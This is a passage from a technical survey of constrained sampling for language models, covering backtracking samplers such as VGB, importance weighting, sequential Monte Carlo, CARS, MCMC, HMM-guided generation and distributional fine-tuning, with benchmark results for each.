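Delays like this are plausible in practice, since a half-written line of code can be hard to judge until it is complete. Rohatgi and colleagues imitated this with blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block showed whether the earlier bits had an odd or even sum, and the rule required an even sum in every block. Networks quickly learned to read the last bit but were slow to learn to tell from the earlier bits whether the sum was even. Their estimates were therefore good at the end of each block but uninformative one bit earlier, where the decision had to be made.

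### Why some errors do not add up

With the exact next-token rule, the V terms cancel along the text. With an estimate V̂, the program has to divide by N(prefix), the average of V̂ over the base model's next tokens, to make the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying along a text y gives

q(y) = p(y) × V̂(y) / N(empty) × product of V̂(prefix) / N(prefix)

where the product runs over the unfinished prefixes of y, apart from the empty one. In the first example, each ratio in the product is 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 = 0.952 after a b, and a long text multiplies many of them together.

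If V̂(prefix) equals N(prefix) everywhere, all these ratios are 1 and only p(y)V̂(y)/V̂(empty) remains. This is the exact target distribution for a slightly different criterion, which weights each finished text y by V̂(y). Rohatgi and colleagues call such an estimate consistent and prove that its errors do not grow with length.

Suppose instead that a criterion gives a weight of 1.1 to texts that contain no c and end in a, and 1 to other texts without a c. Its exact future values are also within 10% of the correct ones. But steering by them changes only the last letter's probabilities, so the total variation distance is 0.024 at any length.

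A network that learns to predict V for each prefix has no particular reason to be consistent. An implicit value function is consistent by construction. One way to get one is to train a second language model, q′, towards the target and use the ratio q′(prefix)/p(prefix) as the estimate. Averaging this ratio over the base model's next tokens gives

Σ p(token | prefix) × q′(prefix + token) / p(prefix + token) = q′(prefix) / p(prefix)

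because the next-token probabilities of q′ add up to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier experiments found implicit value functions better at steering individual tokens than networks trained to predict the value directly.

Long texts are still difficult when the value function is consistent. A language model that writes "a" 52.4% of the time also has a consistent implicit value function, but it produces the same biased text as before, and its implicit estimate for a run of 100 "a"s is 105 times too high. Staying within 10% of the truth at every prefix is therefore a much stricter requirement for a consistent estimate, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

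### A sampler that can delete tokens

Their remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The empty text is the root, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished texts are the leaves. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty text.
2. Give each possible next token the weight p(token | prefix) × V̂(prefix + token). Give deleting the last token the weight V̂(prefix).
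3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, pick one of these moves at random, in proportion to its weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the result is a finished text, return it. If not, start again.

The only possible moves are additions when the text is empty and a single deletion when it is finished. The pauses in step 3 serve a mathematical purpose, because without them the text's length would always alternate between odd and even.

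In the first example with ε = 0.1, the walk writes slightly too many a's but also deletes them slightly more often than b's. When it moves from an unfinished text, it deletes an a 51.2% of the time and a b 48.8%. In the second example, it deletes a 0 65% of the time and a 1 only 41%, so it does use the late information.

We can see why the walk reaches the target by giving each connection between a prefix and one of its extensions a strength of p(extension) × V̂(extension). The weights in step 2 are these strengths divided by p(prefix), which is the same for every move from that prefix, so the walk picks each connection with probability proportional to its strength. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total strength of the point's connections. A finished text has only one connection, of strength p(y)V̂(y). If the estimate for finished texts is exact,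 this equals p(y)c(y), and the walk visits finished texts in the proportions of q*. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect how much time the walk spends there, but not these proportions.

Sinclair and Jerrum introduced a walk of this kind in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into almost perfectly uniform samples of them. VGB extends the walk to non-uniform base models and to criteria with more than two values.

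### What it costs and what it assumes

Suppose the final weights are exact and every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of V. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a run of about H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller factors, ends on a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). When it does, the distribution of that text is within total variation distance δ of the target. More steps can make δ as small as desired, even if the estimates don't improve.

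The H² is easiest to understand when V̂ is perfect. The weights of the possible additions then sum to V(prefix), the same as the weight for deletion, so the text is equally likely to grow or shrink. A random walk like this takes about H² steps to cover a distance of H. It also spends only about 1/(2H) of its time at finished texts, so getting one takes on the order of H runs, or H³ steps in total. For 100 tokens, H³ is a million, while ordinary generation takes 100 steps. Making the walk pause longer at finished texts would reduce the total to about H², which may be close to the limit for methods like this.

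The assumption about the final weights is easy to meet if a program or reward model can score the finished text. It fails if, for instance, the text must give a correct answer that nobody knows. No method can then be sure of converging to the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case, which also requires the estimates to be accurate only on average over texts from the target. After a number of steps proportional to H⁵, VGB gives each text at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its target probability, except for texts that together make up a small share δ of the target's probability. Good texts are therefore not too rare in its output, though their proportions may be wrong.

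It is uncertain whether trained estimates satisfy even the weaker assumption. Networks usually learn from the base model's own texts, and accuracy on those texts doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. In one counterexample, the base model writes random bits, the target contains only texts whose first half is all zeros, and one secret text has more than half of the target's probability. An estimate that ignores the secret text can still be almost perfectly accurate on average, because the base model hardly ever starts with so many zeros. For 40-bit texts, its average error is about one part in a million.

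### Tests on brackets

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings of 32 brackets, most of them square. They then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained an estimate of V on 10,000 of its completions. The table shows results for 3,000 new completions by each method, without a final check of whether the brackets balanced.

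| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Different correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each block of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Random choice by V̂ among 32 blocks of 4 tokens | 544 | 64.5% | 140 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

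No competing method matched VGB on both accuracy and variety. The methods that were more accurate, apart from VGB's own variant with momentum, produced at most 18 different correct texts. One method produced slightly more variety but was far less accurate.

The gain is less useful when the finished text can be checked, as it can for brackets. Token-by-token steering that restarts after each failure would need about 29 steps per correct text, compared with 422 for VGB. The reason to use VGB would then be how well its texts match the target distribution.

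Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 difficult openings, using the exact rule at the end so that every method returned only balanced strings. They compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's outputs with those in samples from the target. The average error was 0.39 with token-by-token steering and 0.25 with VGB, which did better on all 12 openings. This is only a rough measure, since two quite different distributions could have opening brackets in similar positions.

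Rejection sampling from the base model would have had no error. It took an average of 604 steps per text, compared with 416 for VGB, although VGB was slower on two openings. VGB's figure also excludes the 10,000 completions used to train the estimate. These were 17 tokens each, so VGB would take fewer steps overall only after generating about 900 texts from the same opening.

The version with momentum tends to keep adding or keep deleting, which cut the number of steps by a factor of five. But its distribution was no closer to the target than that of token-by-token steering.

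In all these experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished text it reached. This saves a lot of time, but Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the output, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover what they tested.

When token-by-token steering failed, its first mistake was often between the fourth and eighth of the 17 tokens, and the estimated value dropped soon afterwards. This also supports the idea behind VGB, because a sampler that could go back could have used that drop as a warning long before the end.

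### Tests on code and ordinary text

The advantage was smaller on a real language model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was asked to write a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. With an exact final check, VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than token-by-token steering did, with an error of 70 rather than 92. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object in the lists or in the share of distinct test cases, and both had less variety than the target.

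The result also depended on the value network's input. In a test of accuracy, VGB had an advantage when the network received the average of the model's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it received only the state at the last token.

A third experiment used a formula instead of a trained estimate. The same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Unaided, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The estimate for any prefix without an "e" was α^(tokens left), with α between 0.1 and 0.5. In token-by-token steering, α cancels and the method reduces to masking. In VGB, α affects how often the walk deletes a token. If the allowed next tokens have total probability s under the base model, the odds of deleting rather than adding are α to s. At α = 0.5, the walk deletes about a third of the time when 99% of the probability is on allowed tokens, and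 98% of the time when only 1% is.

VGB therefore tends to backtrack where masking would force an unlikely token. One masked output, for example, contained "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent over a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities.

### Other ways to backtrack

The method Botta and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025 uses a fixed rule instead of a random choice. After the model writes each token, a trained verifier judges whether the text so far can still lead to a valid whole. If not, the program deletes the last B tokens and rewrites them, taking the base model's most probable token each time. A quota limits how often it can do this.

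Botta and colleagues chose the most probable tokens because unusual prefixes seemed to cause the model's mistakes. This suits their aim of producing one valid text, but it favours common wordings and so moves the output away from q*. They report that their method, tested with CodeLlama on Python test cases, had better efficiency, accuracy and diversity than methods that can't delete. The user has to choose B and the quota, whereas VGB calculates its probability of deleting from the estimates.

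Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, ask how to reach a correct answer in the fewest steps, without regard to the distribution. They assume that the program has access to the average number of further steps each partial solution would need. The best strategy is then to generate a next step, keep it if it lowers this number, and otherwise discard it and try again from the same place, and it never helps to return to an earlier point.

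This changes when the numbers are only estimates. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that worst-case errors of a fixed percentage can make the search take exponentially long. Their result is compatible with VGB's guarantee because the two concern errors in different quantities. If the chance of success halves with every remaining step, a 10% error over 100 steps is an error of 10 steps, which changes the estimated chance by a factor of about 1,000. That is far more than VGB's theorem allows for with a practical amount of computation.

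The practical version can therefore return to any earlier point, and it favors promising ones. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 81% of problems with GPT-4, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, an established search method, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. For the 81% figure, a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. On crosswords, it completed three puzzles instead of one, out of only 20.

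If the walk can delete only from the end, correcting an early mistake means deleting everything written after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the walk to models that fill in blanks in any order. The adapted walk can blank out any block of the text, and favours blocks whose removal leaves a more promising remainder.

In *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, Jeon and Tao (2026) extend the approach to models with continuous outputs, which turn random noise into a finished sample in stages. Their sampler returns to earlier stages by adding noise again. They prove that it converges to the exact target despite errors in the intermediate scores, and that the expected number of updates to reach a finished sample grows only in proportion to the number of stages. The proof relies on regularity conditions, and the experiments cover cases simple enough to derive the correct distribution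 mathematically.

For ordinary language models, VGB's main practical weakness is that its steps must run one after another. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for methods that grow many prefixes at once, which take time proportional to H when run in parallel.

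## Can extra computation recover the right distribution?

VGB reaches the target distribution by deleting tokens and generating again. Most other methods draw several texts and correct for how they drew them. They can do this because each text's distortion is easy to compute except for Z, which is the same for every text and cancels when texts are compared.

### Importance weights

Let m be the distribution that the program really samples from, which statisticians call the proposal. The importance weight of a text is

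w(y) = p(y) c(y) / m(y)

The weights are small for texts that the proposal m produces too often and large for texts it produces too rarely. The average weight over draws from m is Z if m can produce every text in the target. The program draws k texts from m and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. As k grows, the distribution of the returned text approaches q*.

If the proposal is masking, the weight of a valid text is α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T, where α_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. The five-bit grammar accepts 00000, which has a weight of 1/16, and all 16 strings that start with 1, which each have a weight of 1. Masking alone produces 00000 with probability 50%. Drawing two strings and choosing one with probability proportional to its weight lowers this to 28%. Four draws lower it to 13%, and sixteen lower it to 6.6%, close to the correct 5.9%.

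For long texts, the weights become very unequal. Suppose α is independently either 1 or 0.5 at each of 100 steps, with equal probability. A text has 50 low values on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and each one halves its weight. A text with 45 low values therefore has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of a text with 50. A few texts dominate the choice, and the computation used to finish the others is largely wasted.

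### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation, so that the program can drop a poor text before finishing it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe it as a loop over k unfinished texts, known as particles:

1. Extend: draw the next token of each particle from the proposal.
2. Weight: compute how much the new token changes each particle's importance weight. With masking as the proposal, this factor is α.
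3. Resample: draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then give them all equal weight and go back to step 1.

Suppose three particles in the five-bit example have reached 00, 10 and 11. After a first 0, the mask allowed only another 0, which had a probability of 0.5 under the base model.

| Particle | α at the second bit | Share of the weight | Expected copies |
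|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 11 | 1 | 40% | 1.2 |

Resampling might produce 10, 11 and 11. The two copies of 11 then continue independently and can become different texts. The particle 00 disappears with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The same penalty applies to any surviving copy at the next bit.

### Twist functions

In this example, the first bit was the mistake, but it affected the weights only at the second bit. A twist function ψ can make the penalty arrive earlier by estimating each prefix's future value V. The factor in step 2 becomes

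p(token | prefix) ψ(prefix + token) / [ m(token | prefix) ψ(prefix) ]

The twist ψ must equal c(y) for a finished text. Multiplying the factors along the text then cancels the intermediate values of ψ and leaves the ordinary importance weight, up to a constant. Errors in the twist therefore slow convergence but don't change the distribution the method converges to. The same errors would distort the output of token-by-token steering, however many texts it produced.

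The ideal twist is V. If the particles are 0, 1 and 1 after the first bit, their values are 1/16, 1 and 1, so the first particle has 1/33 of the weight and disappears 91% of the time. With an exact V, the program could also draw tokens by the exact next-token rule, so one particle would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) train a network to supply the twist. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, object that this requires computationally intensive fine-tuning. Using the rule's own check on prefixes as the twist takes less computation, but the check can only remove particles that have broken the rule, not rank the rest.

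Loula and colleagues (2025) use masking as the proposal. Lipkin and colleagues explain that this approach splits the rule into a fast check and a slow one, and must still run the fast check on large sets of tokens. Dang and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo with a masking proposal on Spider, a set of questions to translate into SQL queries. With one particle, which is ordinary masking, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.8% correctly. Accuracy rose to 65.4% with four particles and 67.2% with eight.

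### Weights without checking every token

Computing α means checking the whole vocabulary. This is quick if an automaton supplies a table, but some rules need a parser or a simulator to run separately for each token. Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), checks only the tokens it draws:

1. Draw a token from the base model's next-token probabilities and check it. If it fails, remove it and draw again. The first token that passes extends the text.
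2. Leave the failed tokens out and keep drawing until a token passes for the second time. It may be the same token as before, and it serves only to estimate α.
3. Estimate α as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens that failed in step 1 and n is the number that failed in both steps.

The chosen token has exactly the same distribution as under masking. The estimate of α is rough but correct on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to converge to the right target.

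We can check this with one allowed token of probability 0.6 and one forbidden token of probability 0.4. With probability 0.36, the first draw in each step is the allowed token, and the estimate is 1. With probability 0.24, the forbidden token turns up only in step 2, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.4, it turns up in step 1, and the estimate is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The average is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6, which matches the allowed token's probability.

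AWRS usually checks two or three tokens per step. It checks more when single forbidden tokens are about as likely as all the allowed tokens combined, so it runs faster on models that already follow the rule. On a pattern-matching task, full masking took 6.9 seconds per text, while the adaptive search without weights took 0.13 seconds and was about equally accurate.

Lipkin and colleagues compared five methods using versions of Llama 3.1 8B. "Ten drafts" means drawing ten complete texts from the base model and returning a random valid one. The scores are percentages, except the molecule score, which measures drug-likeness and is scaled here to 100.

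| Task | Base model | Masking | Ten drafts | Rule as twist, 10 particles | AWRS, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| JSON documents | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

The weights helped on the first three tasks, where the checks on unfinished texts missed some that could no longer meet the criteria. The weights made no difference on the last two tasks, where the checks were exact.

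The JSON and pattern scores aren't evidence about the distribution, because they measure only whether the output is valid, not whether its content improved. The planning result is the most impressive, because the model had to state the correct goal in a formal language. For SQL, drawing ten drafts did almost as well as AWRS in about half the time (2.8 seconds compared with 5.3).

### Learning from failed attempts

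ASAp, which Park and colleagues proposed alongside the five-bit example, uses information from earlier attempts to guide later ones, unlike ordinary rejection sampling. It generates each text under the mask and records how much probability the mask removed after each prefix. It then uses this record to lower its estimates of V, which start at 1 for every allowed prefix. In the five-bit grammar, generating 00000 once lowers the estimate for a first 0 to its true value of 1/16.

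A real grammar has far too many prefixes to explore this way quickly, and the estimates can get worse before they improve. When ASAp explores a branch, its estimate for that branch falls, while the estimates for unexplored branches stay at the maximum of 1. This probably explains why the intermediate distributions can be skewed. On scripts for testing the SQLite database, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* found that 100 texts from ASAp were further from the target distribution than texts from plain masking.

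*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler, CARS, that keeps the record of failed attempts but does not use the mask. CARS draws from the base model restricted to texts it has not yet ruled out. If an attempt breaks the rule, CARS discards the whole text, rules out every text that begins with the same invalid prefix, and starts again. Each remaining text's probability is its base-model probability divided by the same constant, so valid texts keep their correct ratios. Every accepted text, including the first, is therefore an exact sample from the target.

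In the five-bit example, 17 of the 32 strings are valid, so the first attempt succeeds 53% of the time. If it produces 01101, CARS rules out all strings that start with 01, and the success rate rises to 17/24, or 71%. After a later failure that starts with 001, the rate rises to 17/20, or 85%.

After a failed attempt, CARS also rules out forbidden tokens that the attempt didn't choose. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1. After the failed attempt "0++", a sampler that excludes only the failed prefix rules out about 9% of the base model's probability. CARS rules out 63%, because it also excludes the other symbols that the grammar forbids at each position in the attempt.

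### A random walk over valid texts

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) improves a finished text through a series of random changes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* starts with a text y generated under the mask. At each step, the program keeps a random prefix of y and regenerates the rest under the mask to get a candidate y′. It then replaces y with y′ with probability

min( 1, p(y′) g(y | y′) / [ p(y) g(y′ | y) ] )

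where g(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Both texts are valid, so the unknown Z cancels. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and it ensures that the text's distribution approaches q*.

In the simplest version, the program always regenerates the whole text, and the fraction becomes the ratio of the two importance weights. If the current string starts with 1 and the candidate is 00000, the program accepts the candidate one time in 16. It always accepts a change from 00000 to a string that starts with 1. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 6.9% after five.

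In the paper's experiments on a set of program-synthesis problems, this simple version also converged fastest. After ten steps, its estimated KL divergence from the target was about a fifth of masking's. Keeping a prefix, whether a random one or one ending where the model was uncertain, reduced the divergence by only half or slightly more.

### What exactness is worth

ASAp, sequential Monte Carlo and MCMC are exact only in the limit, so a user has to choose the number of samples, particles or steps without knowing how close to the target they will get. Parys and colleagues compared their exact sampler with two of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for 1,034 Spider queries and for collecting 100 valid, distinct molecules.

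| Method | Distribution | Texts per SQL query | SQL accuracy | Texts for 100 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Distorted | 1.00 | 52.5% | 100 |
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 2.06 | 57.6% | 793 |
| Rejection, remembering failed prefixes | Exact | 1.39 | 57.4% | 220 |
| CARS | Exact | 1.11 | 57.8% | 183 |
| AWRS, 10 particles | Converges | 10 | 56.7% | 1,000 |
| MCMC, 10 steps | Converges | 10 | 56.9% | 1,000 |

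The results in the SQL column are a good reason to try rejection sampling first. The base model wrote a syntactically valid query about half the time, so rejection sampling needed only about two attempts on average to produce an exact sample, while each approximate method generated ten texts.

Getting closer to the target distribution improved the answers, but the gains shrank quickly. The exact methods beat masking by about 5 points on SQL. AWRS and MCMC had about twice the KL divergence of CARS, yet their accuracy was within about a point of CARS's, a difference smaller than the variation between trials.

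Results were similar in fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Inputs from CARS exercised about 7,985 lines of an XML parser's code, compared with 7,965 for MCMC and 7,115 for masking. In the SQLite tests of *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the versions of MCMC that were further from the target distribution covered slightly more code than the closer ones. Staying close to the base model's distribution helps only as far as that distribution suits the task.

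### Replacing the language model with a simpler one

Ctrl-G (Zhang et al., 2024) uses the shortcut for computing V that works when both the model and the rule have bounded memory. It fits a hidden Markov model to texts from the language model and uses this simpler model only to estimate V. A hidden Markov model moves between H hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the next state and for the token it emits.

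The rule is an automaton. Write V_n(h, s) for the probability that the text passes when the simple model is in state h, the automaton is in state s, and n tokens remain. With no tokens left, V₀ is 1 if the text may end in s and 0 otherwise. The other values follow by working backwards:

V_n(h, s) = Σ P(h′ | h) P(token | h′) V_{n−1}(h′, s′)

The sum runs over the next hidden states h′ and the tokens, and s′ is the automaton's state after the token. The computation grows in proportion to the text's length, the automaton's size and H².

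During generation, the program averages these values over the hidden states that the prefix makes likely and multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the result. A token that can't lead to a valid text gets an estimate of zero, so the rule always holds. An inaccurate simple model only makes some valid texts too likely and others too rare.

Dang and colleagues correct this inaccuracy by using the guided probabilities as a proposal in sequential Monte Carlo. They also mask tokens that can't lead to a valid text within the length limit, whereas ordinary masking allows prefixes whose valid completions are all too long. In their tests of function calls written in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking with 16 particles satisfied the rule 95.4% of the time. Accounting for the limit raised this to 100%. Generation was 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with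 8% for ordinary masking.

Adding the hidden Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower, depending on H. On Spider, the guided proposal scored lower than masking with one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) but higher with eight (69.1% against 67.2%). The stricter mask alone scored 69.0% with eight particles, so the hidden Markov model added almost nothing to that result.

The hidden Markov model helped more on the function calls, but comparing methods by number of particles overstates its benefit. Judging by the reported speeds, two particles with the largest hidden Markov model took slightly more computation than sixteen with ordinary masking, and they scored 69.2% against 69.7% for masking. The smallest hidden Markov model seems a better use of computation, since it reached 71.5% with sixteen particles.

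Ctrl-G requires a deterministic automaton, in which each token leads from the current state to at most one next state. A nondeterministic automaton can allow several next states, which can make it exponentially smaller. The Spider grammar needed about 32,000 states in nondeterministic form, while Dang and colleagues' computer ran out of memory building the deterministic version. But a text can follow several paths through a nondeterministic automaton, and the backward sum counts it once for each path. Importance weights can correct for this overcounting.

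In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) avoid the double counting by assigning each text one official path and estimating the sum from random samples. They prove that the running time grows only polynomially and that the error stays within a chosen limit. This limit applies to the hidden Markov model's value, so it doesn't cover the difference between that model and the language model.

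### When required actions are rare

In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to plans for household robots. A plan must be well-formed JSON, and its actions must be possible. For example, the robot must open a dishwasher before putting a plate in it. A single automaton for both requirements would have had 350 million states and needed 107 terabytes of memory. They used one automaton for the tokens and another for the actions, which reduced the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

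They also replaced the fitted model of actions with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama 3 8B solved in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. All the constrained versions enforced the same rules.

| Guidance | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
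| No constraints | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Masking | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Uniform model | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Fitted model | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

The fitted model did slightly worse on three of the four. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this to actions that a task requires but the language model rarely generates. The actions for sleeping and for plugging in an appliance did not occur in about 100 million sampled tokens. The fitted model therefore gave them almost no probability, and the guidance penalised steps that the rules required. Sampling the fitting texts at a higher temperature made them more varied but did not produce the missing actions.

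A faithful copy of the language model should assign these actions low probability, so this is only partly an estimation error. But 100 million tokens without a single example can't show how the probability of these actions varies between situations, and guidance depends on that comparison. The differences in the table are only a few points, however. Because the program always took the highest-scoring token, the results measure how many tasks it completed, not how well it sampled from q*.

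### A learned correction to masking

Özgü and colleagues estimate V from information that a masking program already has: the parser's state, the scanner's progress within the current symbol, and the candidate token. Their correction, SHIM, follows FUDGE's method. They train a small classifier on 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar, labelled by whether the finished text was valid, and use it to reweight the tokens that the mask allows.

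They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. Logistic regression, the simpler of their two full classifiers, had a KL divergence equal to or lower than masking's on 12 of them. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The correction may save time by avoiding choices that force the model into long completions.

The difference in running time was far larger on a full SQL grammar, where ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one text and SHIM needed 3 to 4 seconds. Özgü and colleagues explain that ASAp separately tracks every possible parse of the unfinished text, and the number of parses can grow rapidly in a grammar with many similar names. This comparison is extreme, and ASAp is an old method. In a small pilot on the same kinds of task, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid text, and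 MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid text.

There is less evidence on accuracy for SQL, which covers only four queries. On one that combined two tables, masking had a KL divergence of 0.25 and the logistic regression 0.38. SHIM's errors also don't shrink as it generates more texts. A program could correct them by using SHIM as the proposal in sequential Monte Carlo, but this would require running several particles.

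### Particle collapse and rare valid texts

Resampling can make the particles too similar. Each round replaces some of them with copies of others, so after enough rounds they all descend from the same early prefix. With ten equally weighted particles, any two have a 1/10 chance of being copied from the same parent in each round. If the program resamples after each of 100 tokens, the chance that two finished texts descend from different first-step particles is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Unequal weights make this chance even smaller. The ten texts will almost certainly begin with the same words, though they may end differently.

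This matters less if the user wants only one text. For varied output, the program can run several separate groups of particles and take one text from each, but each group adds a full run's computation. Programs commonly slow the collapse by resampling only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective number of particles, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example with 00, 10 and 11, it is 2.5²/2.25, or about 2.8 out of 3, so a program that waited for it to fall below half the number of particles would not have resampled yet.

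Sequential Monte Carlo also can't help if nothing in the unfinished texts indicates whether they will pass. The particles' weights then stay equal until the end, so running k particles amounts to drawing k complete texts. If only one text in ten million is valid, all k will almost certainly fail.

CARS has trouble when failed texts have little in common. Parys and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a particular token at position 20, where each failure rules out only one of an enormous number of 19-token openings. In one of their tests, models had to write SQLite test scripts with the grammar in the prompt. With the Qwen models, no exact method produced 100 valid scripts in 2,000 attempts.

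SHIM has the same problem before generation starts, because its 1,000 training texts may not include a valid one. Parys and colleagues suggest that approximate methods may be more practical in such cases. With an exact check on prefixes, these methods can still return valid texts, but the output doesn't show how far its distribution is from the target.

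## Can the model be trained to satisfy the criterion by itself?

Rejection sampling, particles and random walks repeat their extra computation for every text. Training instead changes the model's parameters so that ordinary generation comes close to the target distribution q*. *Proof Flow* (2024), which trains a model to write formal proofs, calls this amortisation, because the extra computation happens once, during training, and all later requests benefit from it.

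In general, a trained model can only approximate q*, because for some criteria no fast left-to-right model matches q*. The kind of error the model makes depends on what the training minimises.

### Distributional policy gradients

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start by writing down the target as an energy-based model, p(y)c(y), without dividing by Z. They then train a new model, π, to minimise

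KL(q*‖π) = Σ q*(y) log( q*(y) / π(y) )

Only log π(y) depends on the new model's parameters, so this amounts to raising the average log-probability that π gives to texts from q*. With samples from q*, it would be ordinary training on examples. Since there are none, the method uses importance weights:

1. Draw a text y from a proposal m, which at first is the base model.
2. Adjust the parameters to raise log π(y), with a step proportional to p(y)c(y)/m(y).
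3. From time to time, estimate whether π is closer to q* than m is. If so, use π as the new proposal.

Step 2 can leave out Z because it would scale every adjustment equally. Step 3 needs an estimate of Z, which is the average importance weight. Updating the proposal lets more drafts pass and contribute to training, which helps most when the criterion is rarely met.

A draft that fails a hard rule has zero weight, so the model learns nothing from it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts Z from the weight when π itself is the proposal, so that failed drafts become less likely. This makes the adjustments less noisy without changing their average. In a test that required the word "amazing", with 256 drafts per adjustment, the model used the word in half its texts after a million drafts, but never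 reached half without the subtraction.

Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 criteria on GPT-2, including required words, topics and classifier labels. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty satisfied the criteria slightly more often than their own method but produced less varied text. When the criterion was "very positive", two texts made up 4,418 and 3,560 of its 10,000 samples. The more frequent one began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The examples they print from their own method each occurred once. Texts from their method still failed the criteria fairly often, though the success rate was rising when they stopped training.

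### Criteria about averages

The same method can impose a condition on the model's outputs taken together. Khalifa and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies. The model wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and they set a goal of 50%. A filter that judges each text separately can't express this goal, because no single biography violates it.

Among all distributions that meet the goal, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same weight w, leaves the others alone, and renormalises. If the base model's share is s and the goal is g, then

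w = g(1 − s) / ( s(1 − g) )

which is 12.5 here. With several goals, each feature has its own weight. The program draws a batch of texts from the base model and adjusts the weights until the weighted averages match the goals.

Once w is known, any sampler can use it as an ordinary criterion. Rejection sampling would keep every biography of a woman and 8% of the others, or about one draft in seven overall. A reward of 1 for biographies of women, with β = 1/log w, or about 0.40, has exactly the same target, so Korbak and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that methods which reward single texts can't define such goals. But nobody can choose β correctly without first measuring the base model.

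Dymetman makes a similar point about hard rules and suggests specifying the desired pass rate instead of β. A pass rate of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it passes half the time.

Training brought the biographies closer to the goals but did not fully meet them. The share about women rose to about 36%. When the goals were 40% each for science and art and 10% each for business and sports, science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, art reached 32%, business 10% and sports 12%. The hardest combination of goals was to write only about scientists, half of them women. In that case, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women.

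### The two directions of KL divergence

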